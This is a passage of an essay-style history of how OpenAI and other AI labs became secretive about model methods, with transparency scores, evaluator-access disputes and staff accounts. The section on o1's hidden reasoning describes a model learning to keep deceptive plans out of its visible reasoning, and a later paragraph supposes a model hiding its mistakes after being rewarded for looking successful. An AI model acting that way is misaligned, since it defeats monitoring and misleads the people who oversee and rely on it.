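He also doubted that competition and safety were the only reasons. Artists were then suing Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, over a training set whose contents were public, and a company that hides its data is harder to sue. When Vincent asked whether legal liability played a part, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. Sutskever did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say for certain that the data included no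 pirated material. Authors and newspapers began suing OpenAI later in 2023, so the legal risk was real, but the lawsuits don't establish that this risk influenced the decision in March.

William Falcon, who ran the AI software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI was entitled to make a business decision but said that withholding GPT-4's methods set a bad precedent. He asked how outside researchers could propose a remedy if the model went wrong. Sutskever conceded that this concern had merit and said it would be good for more people to study the models. OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose, which helps researchers study how the model behaves but not find out why it behaves that way.

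Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but she objected to individual companies making such decisions. She wanted agreed practices, and independent third parties to scrutinise the risks of particular models.

Others made fun of the name. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) includes several suggestions that the company become "ClosedAI". Some of the mockery came from people with interests of their own. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open-source AI. Musk had complained the month before that OpenAI had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company", which he hadn't intended. In 2016 he had agreed that OpenAI would share less science, but not that it would profit from doing so.

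Most of these critics compared GPT-4 with the promise OpenAI made in 2015, rather than with ChatGPT or even GPT-3. Although expectations may have changed inside OpenAI, people outside still remembered the original ones.

### The promise to consult third parties

Right after refusing to give details, OpenAI wrote that it planned to make "further technical details available to additional third parties", who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

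This is the closest any of the GPT reports comes to the formal process for secrecy that OpenAI had once said it expected to create. It was a modest version, because OpenAI had already made the decision, would choose the advisers, and did not promise to follow their advice or publish it.

OpenAI has not publicly named any such advisers or reported what they recommended. It may have consulted people in confidence, so this doesn't prove that it broke the promise, but the public saw no result. In May 2024, Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored GPT-4 zero for disclosing the size of its training data, and quoted the original refusal as the explanation. Outside testers examined GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, but that is different from advising on whether to publish how it was made.

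### One more step, or a break?

The four reports make it possible to see which details disappeared when.

| | GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, width and other dimensions | Layers and width, with changes from GPT-1 | Layers and width, with changes from GPT-2 | "Transformer-style" |
| Size | No total, but readers could calculate it | Four sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters | Eight sizes, up to 175 billion parameters | No |
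| Training data | One named collection of over 7,000 books | Method of collection, number of pages, volume | Five sources with their shares, two of them unidentified | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
| Computing power | Only in a blog post: a month on eight chips | No | Yes | Only relative to smaller models |
| Hardware | Only in the blog post | No | Type of chip, but not how many | No |
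| Training settings | Learning rate, batch size, length of training | Batch size | Learning rate, batch size, length of training | No |
| Weights | Public | Public after nine months | Private | Private |

The amount of detail in OpenAI's papers rose and fell. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gave less detail about training GPT-2 than OpenAI had given for the first GPT. It said the learning rate was tuned by hand but didn't give the value, and it left out the computing power used. The GPT-3 paper restored those details and added more, making it the most informative in the series about methods.

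If each major GPT release counts as one step, almost all of the change happened in two steps. OpenAI stopped releasing the weights with GPT-3 and stopped describing its methods with GPT-4. In the March 2023 GPT-4 report, it stopped disclosing the model's size, architecture, data, computing power and training settings all at once. This is evidence against calling the change gradual, because most of the loss of disclosure came with a single release, and outsiders noticed it within hours.

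*Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models*, by Xu and Mustafaraj, compares OpenAI's model reports and usage policies from 2018 to GPT-4. It finds that OpenAI explained its models' limitations and uses more clearly over time but became more opaque about how it developed them. Someone who judged openness by how much OpenAI wrote about risk could have thought the company was becoming more open.

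OpenAI had already released ChatGPT without stating its size, so the move to secrecy with GPT-4 was less abrupt than a comparison with GPT-3 suggests. Withholding GPT-4's methods did more damage because its weights were also private. A team like Meta's could work from the GPT-3 paper, but for GPT-4 it had neither the methods nor the weights.

OpenAI's stated reasons changed more gradually than its disclosures did. In 2019 it gave misuse as the reason for holding back GPT-2. In 2020 it listed misuse after revenue and cost. In 2023 it named competition before safety, and Sutskever confirmed that the order was deliberate. Revenue connects the first reason to the last, because once OpenAI sold access to its models, it could lose customers to anyone who copied them. Karpathy had warned privately in 2018 that open research helps a richer competitor, and OpenAI made a similar argument publicly in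 2023.

Selling access also gave OpenAI user feedback that it could not have obtained from publishing, because people would have run a downloaded model on computers where OpenAI could not see what they typed. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had gone into refining GPT-4.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI also began withholding the text of a model's reasoning. Its o1 model worked through a problem at length in writing before answering, which improved its performance in mathematics and programming. Users saw only a summary of this reasoning, although API customers paid the same rate for the hidden text as for the visible answer.

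OpenAI gave three grounds for keeping o1's reasoning private: the experience of users, its competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the reasoning. Monitoring is useful because a model's reasoning may reveal a plan to deceive someone. A company that shows this text to customers has a motive to train the model to make it presentable, and the model might then learn to leave such plans out of the text while still having them. Keeping the text private lets the company avoid this training. It also protects OpenAI's competitive advantage, because a rival could otherwise collect many of o1's worked solutions and train its own model to imitate them.

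This time OpenAI quickly became somewhat more open. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download and whose reasoning users could read in full. In February OpenAI began showing fuller summaries of its own models' reasoning, though still not the original text. The safety argument for hiding the reasoning had not changed since September, so competition seems to have decided how much users saw.

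### Longer system cards

Meanwhile OpenAI published more about safety. Its system cards for o1 and GPT-5 cover tests of whether the models could help someone make biological weapons or break into computers, how often the models deceived users, and what outside evaluators found. The cards don't give the models' sizes or the computing power used to train them.

System cards were also optional. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI sets this exemption itself and decides which models qualify.

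OpenAI now tells people how to keep their work out of its training data but discloses little about what it has already used. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI collects public web pages with a crawler called GPTBot, which website owners can block. An owner can therefore refuse future visits but cannot find out whether her pages helped to train GPT-4.

### The open-weight models of 2025

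DeepSeek's success also reopened the argument over publishing weights. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and research. He said that the company was discussing it and that, in his own view, it had been on the wrong side of history, as reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* (2025) noted that not everyone at the company agreed. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever, who had since left OpenAI, had predicted that it would soon be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

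People soon began to debate whether secrecy had been good business. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* raised the possibility that the move away from openness had been unnecessary and had even harmed OpenAI. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that value was shifting from models to the systems that businesses build around them. A model that customers could run themselves would let OpenAI reach those who didn't want ChatGPT or the API.

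On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and the smaller about 21 billion, and the licence lets anyone use, alter and sell them. OpenAI published the architecture and said that training the larger model took about 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Users can read the models' full reasoning text.

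Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out what a malicious user could do with the weights. It trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of the high-risk threshold in its own safety policy. This was a more direct test than watching forums for signs of misuse, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, because it measured what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards.

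OpenAI still withheld the training data. It described the data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but did not name the sources or give their shares. In a sense gpt-oss is the reverse of GPT-3, for which OpenAI had published the data mixture and kept the weights. OpenAI also limited the release to models it could give away without serious loss. Two days later it released GPT-5, its new flagship, only through ChatGPT and the API, and did not disclose the model's size.

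## Other labs, and how closed the field is in 2026

Competition might have made OpenAI secretive whatever its founders had promised. Labs that started with different publication practices offer one test of this. Google published much of its AI research, Anthropic never committed to publishing its methods, and Meta released the weights of its best models. Today none of the three publishes enough for outsiders to rebuild its best model.

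### Google

Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, in a public paper in 2017. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that four Google staff researchers said they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of the harm that technology might do. Shortly before one study of content recommendation was published, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone". They then removed all references to Google products, including YouTube. After Google ousted two prominent researchers and rejected their work, executives told a staff meeting in February 2021 that they would change the review procedures before July, according to Reuters (2021).

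Those managers seem to have been protecting Google's reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, competition became the main reason for holding back research. Fortune (2026) recounts that Google declared a "code red" in late 2022 because it feared for its search business. In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, had told his staff that February to hold back papers until the work had gone into products. According to the Post, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Karpathy had complained in 2018 that Google could benefit from OpenAI's published research in the same way.

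In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Brain and DeepMind, under Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described it as the company's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

Two years later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules further. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

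An embargo protects a technical lead, but some of the reported restrictions are harder to explain that way. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions restrictions on papers that showed Google's own models performing worse than others, and on papers that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competitors could not have copied anything valuable from Google's poor results, and OpenAI's customers would have benefited from learning about the weaknesses.

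Some staff felt that their jobs had changed. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former DeepMind engineer told Nolan, adding that these people were then suddenly asked to build products. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

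DeepMind's publication rules were probably not the main reason people left. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is known for publishing its best methods. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. When Apple banned publication before 2016, its researchers could go to Google or Facebook and publish freely. In 2026, no frontier lab in America is clearly more open than DeepMind, so secrecy hurts recruitment much less than it used to.

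### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with former colleagues. Harrison and colleagues say 14 researchers went with him, and cite reports that the split followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested.

Anthropic did not adopt OpenAI's original publishing promise. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it publishes safety research but generally withholds research that makes AI systems more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that it would move toward roughly this policy. Anthropic began with it, so people who joined or funded the company on those terms could not say it had gradually abandoned a custom of publishing its methods.

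Anthropic's stated reason for withholding capability research was safety. Withholding it also protects the company's business of selling access to its models, so outsiders can't tell from the policy alone which reason matters more. Harrison and colleagues argue that AI companies often cite safety when they mainly want to stay ahead of competitors. Sutskever's remarks about GPT-4 support that argument in OpenAI's case, but Anthropic has made no comparable admission.

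### Meta and the Chinese labs

Meta had a commercial reason to be more open than the others. In *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to AI models, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its revenue. He also warned against concentrating power in a few companies.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that it was also the company's first model without open weights, and that independent tests showed it closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta also withheld the architecture and code, according to Quartz (2026). It was considering paid or partner access through an API, and said it hoped to open-source later versions.

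Meta has partly done so. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model for running AI agents (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time.

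Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) implies that Muse Wonder's weights are still private, since Muse Wonder would otherwise be the most capable US open-weight model. Meta now does roughly what OpenAI did in August 2025, releasing the weights of a strong model while keeping those of a stronger one private. The qualifier "US" is necessary because the best open-weight models come from China.

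DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, released the weights of their 2025 flagship models. DeepSeek's paper on R1 also described how the company had trained the model to reason, which OpenAI had not done for o1. Neither company is fully open. For instance, both disclosed how much training data they had used, but did not describe the data in enough detail for another team to reproduce it.

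A company that is behind can gain from giving its model away, because outside programmers improve it and build products on it, and customers who might have paid the leader have a cheaper option. The leader loses more by doing the same, because it has the paying customers. Competition can therefore encourage either openness or secrecy, depending on whether a company is behind or ahead. Consistent with this, Meta closed its main model just as it was catching up.

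### Measuring disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers in 2023, 2024 and 2025. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and training code; 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses it and how the company enforces its rules.

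*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the flagship models they had in May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

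| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | 32 |
| Alibaba | Not scored | Not scored | 26 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

(One passage in the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the average.)

The averages are only weak evidence that companies became more open in 2024 and then closed up again, because the method changed each time. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies that took part disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, revised 36 and made several stricter. They also scored a different group of companies, and only seven of the 23 they approached agreed to write reports, half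 as many as the year before. Some companies did become more secretive. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. But nobody can tell from the totals how much of the 17-point fall came from such cases.

The index also began seven months after GPT-4, so it can't measure the change between 2015 and 2023. Another limit is that every indicator is worth one point. A company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use as for revealing how much computing power it used, although only the second would help someone rebuild the model.

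The breakdown by subject is more useful than the totals. It gives the share of indicators that each company satisfied in 2025.

| | Training data: size, content, access | Computing power | Basic model information | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Rules for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Google | 0% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
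| Meta | 20% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 20% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Alibaba | 20% | 11% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a good deal about safeguards and risks, such as whether a model might help a criminal, but almost nothing about how they built their models. The three companies with open weights, including DeepSeek, did the reverse, so someone who wants to build a similar model will learn more from them.

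OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed nearly the same things. They received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Some agreement is inevitable, since each failed more than half of them. If Anthropic had satisfied a random 46 and OpenAI a random 35, they would have matched on about

100 × (0.46 × 0.35 + 0.54 × 0.65) ≈ 51

indicators. The actual figure is far higher, although OpenAI started with a promise to publish and Anthropic with a policy against publishing capability research.

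IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, and satisfied every indicator on what went into its model. Wan and colleagues conclude from the range of scores that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, since the market doesn't force companies to be either open or secretive. But IBM was not competing at the frontier. It estimated that its model cost $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, so openness helps it win customers. Wan and colleagues themselves note that companies disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

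### What outside evaluators may publish

A lab can let a few outsiders examine a model closely while telling the public very little. In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for the labs in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

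In private, both companies were asking for significant control over what evaluators published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the talks, who said the labs feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a competitor. The two sides discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time.

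Another person who had dealt with the labs told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes because the company rewarded it for appearing successful. She can't fully explain the problem without describing the reward, which is part of the training method. If the company removes that description, readers learn that the model hides mistakes but not whether the next model is likely to do the same.

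Stan recounts in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over evaluators' reports on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, and that it kept a right to review and approve reports only from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

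The evaluators then gained firmer rights. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have employee-like access. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

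These terms are better than the ones OpenAI set for GPT-2, when universities studying the model needed the company's written approval to publish. But in 2019 anyone who doubted the universities' findings could read how GPT-2 worked. With the newest models, the public has to rely much more on the evaluators.

The labs also still choose who evaluates them. In September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the new access produces useful results.

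### Disclosure by law, and proofs without models

Until recently no American law required a lab to publish how it managed its models' risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and limit serious risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

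Neither law requires a company to publish a model's size, training data or training procedure, and California lets companies redact trade secrets. A lab could comply fully and still withhold everything OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. The laws require the kind of safety reporting that the leading labs already did more of.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on data by requiring developers to publish a summary of what they trained a model on. Penalties began to apply in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this to improve disclosure in later editions of their index, since companies have been most secretive about training data. They judged that the Act otherwise requires little public disclosure from developers.

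Labs have meanwhile published some major results in full. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so others can check it without knowing how Anthropic built Claude. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed the result with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

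The month before, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which describes a method for solving a basic problem in logic much faster than a leading hypothesis in computer science had allowed. Anthropic reported in the paper that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Other researchers could study the algorithm without access to that model.

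Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, because a proof contains all the evidence needed to check it. But to check a claim that a model is safe, an outsider needs the model or a detailed account of how the lab built and tested it.

A lab may also have a good reason not to release a model. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it had fallen short in safety tests. But a lab can still use a capable model it keeps private to do research and build the next one, and the public may not learn what the model can do until the lab announces a result.

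### Competition or creep

If competition caused the secrecy, labs with different publishing customs should end up withholding the same things. They should become more secretive when a competitor threatens them, and guard most closely what a competitor could copy. A lab that loses little by giving its work away would probably stay open.

Google began to prioritize products over publishing papers three months after ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods a month later. Despite their different beginnings, OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose almost the same things, and both say far more about safety than about data or computing power. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were trying to catch up, released their models' weights for free, and OpenAI released weights again after DeepSeek's success.

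If the norm had instead drifted at each lab, we would expect small steps that are hard to date. Google's conduct from 2020 to 2025 fits this a little, since managers first softened papers, then delayed them for products and then put some under embargo. But Dean announced the largest of these changes to his whole division. Meta's change was equally plain on launch day, when Muse Spark came out without public weights. Somebody at each of these two companies openly made a decision, whether or not the staff had a say in it, whereas Anthropic had never promised openness.

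Competition is therefore the better explanation of why all the American frontier labs became secretive about their methods. It explains less well how far each lab went, partly because the labs did not act independently. They hired one another's researchers and watched one another's releases. Once OpenAI had announced a leading model without stating its size, another lab could do the same and attract less criticism. The EFF had predicted in 2019 that labs would follow a respected competitor in this way.

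Such imitation could spread a norm gradually across the field, even if each company changed abruptly. *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an Interconnects essay by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its entire training process, gives a small example. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT with hardly any documentation. The essay calls this "minor in a single instance" but argues that it influences what the whole industry accepts as adequate disclosure. It also attributes the trend to AI's change from a research field into a product business, so it supports both explanations.

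A company under competitive pressure can also delay publication instead of withholding its methods permanently. DeepMind's embargo lasts six months, after which a paper can still be published. OpenAI could have protected its lead by withholding GPT-4's methods for a year or two, while that lead was valuable, and then publishing them. By the time it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, competitors had little to gain from copying the model, but OpenAI had still not disclosed the model's size.

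## How staff understood each step

Competition can explain why OpenAI's leaders wanted to publish less, but not why researchers who had joined an open lab went along with them. Some may have agreed that openness was dangerous, or accepted secrecy as necessary to get funding. Those who disliked it may have kept quiet or left.

The evidence is uneven. Policy staff wrote a great deal about GPT-2 while people were still arguing over the decision. Very little of what ordinary employees said in 2023 about withholding GPT-4's methods is public. Former employees have said much more since 2024, but mostly during a dispute over who should control the company, and people remember early events differently once they know how things turned out.

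*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) is the fullest account from the early years. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days in OpenAI's office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and past employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. MIT Technology Review published her report in February 2020, a year after the GPT-2 announcement and four months before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

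### The Charter

In 2018 an OpenAI employee could contradict Elon Musk in front of colleagues, and at least one did. In February, two months before the Charter came out, Musk gave a farewell talk to 50 or 60 staff. Joshua Achiam, a 25-year-old who had started as an intern the year before, interrupted to say that Musk's plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded unsafe and reckless. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam gave this account in court eight years later, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026). Two colleagues, Dario Amodei and David Luan, had given him a small golden trophy inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety", which provides some corroboration.

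Achiam objected to a race, not to secrecy. His colleagues gave out trophies for that sort of interruption, so an employee who disliked the Charter's forecast about publishing could presumably have said so. OpenAI gathered feedback on the Charter, but no employee's comment on the publishing clause seems to have become public.

There is better evidence of what one senior researcher, Amodei, wanted from the Charter. He kept more than 200 pages of notes during his time at OpenAI, and The New Yorker drew on them for an investigation in April 2026. According to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation, he pushed for the clause on assisting a competitor that comes close to AGI first. The summary does not mention him objecting to publishing less.

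By early 2020, OpenAI had tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, and Brockman recited it "like scripture", according to Hao's report, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). The pay rule gave employees a reason to read the Charter, including its prediction that OpenAI would publish less, so employees of that period can't easily say that nobody warned them. The rule also made it awkward to argue against the Charter. A researcher who thought OpenAI was withholding too much could not appeal to the Charter either, because it set no limit on what OpenAI could withhold.

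Hao also reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Altman told staff that foreign rivals were a reason to be less open. Employees would have had trouble testing that reason, because it fits the "security concerns" that the Charter gave as grounds for publishing less and also suits a company that wants to keep its work from domestic competitors.

### GPT-2

The staff who worked on the GPT-2 decision explained it under their own names. Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and six other employees helped write the November 2019 report on the release, and Clark defended the policy to critics while the larger models were still private. Their reason, the risk of misuse, didn't depend on what OpenAI had withheld before and could have persuaded someone who had never heard of the company.

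The staff involved knew that they were departing from the field's custom, but they presented the departure as limited. Employees wouldn't record private doubts in an official report, so it can't show that everyone at the lab agreed. Still, for this step there is solid evidence that informed staff publicly supported the decision on safety grounds at the time.

Many of their colleagues had beliefs that would make such grounds persuasive. Hao reports that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that by early 2020 half of the lab predicted it would arrive within 15 years. The estimates varied widely, and staff treated the vote mostly as a way to bond. But someone who seriously expected machines to outperform people at most work by 2035 would not have needed a commercial motive to think the old publishing habits had to end.

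Hao concluded from her interviews that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had eroded OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She called the lab "obsessed with maintaining secrecy". Many current and former employees would speak only anonymously, because they lacked permission to talk or feared retaliation.

This is the most important evidence from the time because it shows people judging OpenAI against its founding promise rather than against the previous year's model. They also blamed competition and money three years before OpenAI publicly cited competition as a reason for withholding anything. If they had been typical of the staff, it would be hard to argue that nobody inside noticed the norm weakening.

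It is impossible to say how typical they were. The conclusion is Hao's own summary, and she interviewed outsiders as well as employees. When her report came out, some AI-safety researchers complained that its tone was more damning than its contents, although others thought its main criticisms were fair.

### GPT-3

When OpenAI explained to outsiders why it was selling access to GPT-3, it listed revenue first. There seems to be no public record of how its leaders explained the decision to staff, so it is unclear whether employees heard the same reasons in the same order.

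The member of the policy team who described putting models behind a paid interface as "unfinished business from GPT-2" evidently saw it as a continuation of the same safety policy. Someone who thought this way could have seen keeping the weights private for good as a modest extension of having kept them private for nine months. The comparison leaves out that the interface brought in revenue and that outsiders no longer had a date on which they could expect to get the model.

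Towards the end of that year, Altman reportedly stressed at an all-hands meeting how much the non-profit's oversight mattered for putting safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term profit. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) attributes this account to a 2025 court brief by twelve former employees. If they remember correctly, Altman was presenting the non-profit board as the safeguard for anyone worried about the new business. An employee who accepted this could care much less about whether OpenAI published, because they would expect the board to keep the company honest.

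Amodei and his colleagues left around the same time to found Anthropic, apparently for reasons other than secrecy about research. Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, attributes the split to Altman's conduct and to a disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. Amodei objected that Altman had not been transparent about the Microsoft deal, and that he misled people by telling them what they wanted to hear, which they discovered too late.

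When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, Amodei's main safety demand was that OpenAI keep its promise to assist a competitor that got close to AGI first. Tech Brew reports that, as the deal was closing, he discovered it gave Microsoft a veto over any merger with such a competitor. He stayed about another seventeen months. His notes include the sentence "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

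Amodei's complaint was about a lack of candour towards colleagues. He and Clark, who went with him to Anthropic, had both co-written the GPT-3 paper. Anthropic then adopted a policy of withholding most research that would make AI more capable, so some of those who left may have thought that OpenAI published too much about how to build powerful models.

According to *Gods and Demons*, OpenAI's research on how models improve with size, on code generation and on training with human feedback all started as safety projects. Many safety-minded researchers came to feel that the company had turned this work into products that worked against what they believed in. Researchers with that complaint want control over how the company uses their results, and publishing the results would make their problem worse.

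Amodei's notes are better evidence than an interview given years later, because he wrote them as events happened. But journalists chose which passages to publish, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest competitor.

### The recruits of 2021 and 2022

The departures left gaps on OpenAI's safety teams, which were often filled by people from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members regard out-of-control AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. Its donors raised funding for AI safety research above $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, from an average of less than half that over the previous seven years. People on its online forums encouraged members to take jobs at the big labs and watch over them from inside.

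These newcomers had no memory of OpenAI in 2016, and many had a reason to think its openness then had been a mistake. They discussed "acceleration risk", the danger that more competition between companies or countries would speed AI up before anyone had made it safe. Publishing how to build a leading model is a fairly direct way to increase that competition. Research on shifting baselines is mostly about people who would object to a loss if they knew its full size, but a recruit worried about acceleration could have known how far OpenAI had retreated from openness and approved.

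Rosie Campbell's account shows how much staff members' views depended on when they joined. She joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on AI safety. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against the company in May 2026. NeuronFeed quotes her testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined, and that people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but that it became "more like a product-focused organization". The Mendocino Voice (2026) paraphrases her account of the same shift.

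Campbell remembers OpenAI as a research lab, but when she arrived it was already a business that sold access to GPT-3 and kept its best weights private. Someone hired in 2016 might have dated the turn towards products to 2019 or 2020. Both could be right, since each would be describing how the lab had changed since they joined.

Campbell's testimony is stronger evidence than a post or an interview, because she gave it under oath and OpenAI's lawyer questioned her on it. But she described what people worked on and talked about, and the reports of her testimony don't include any complaint that OpenAI had stopped publishing its methods.

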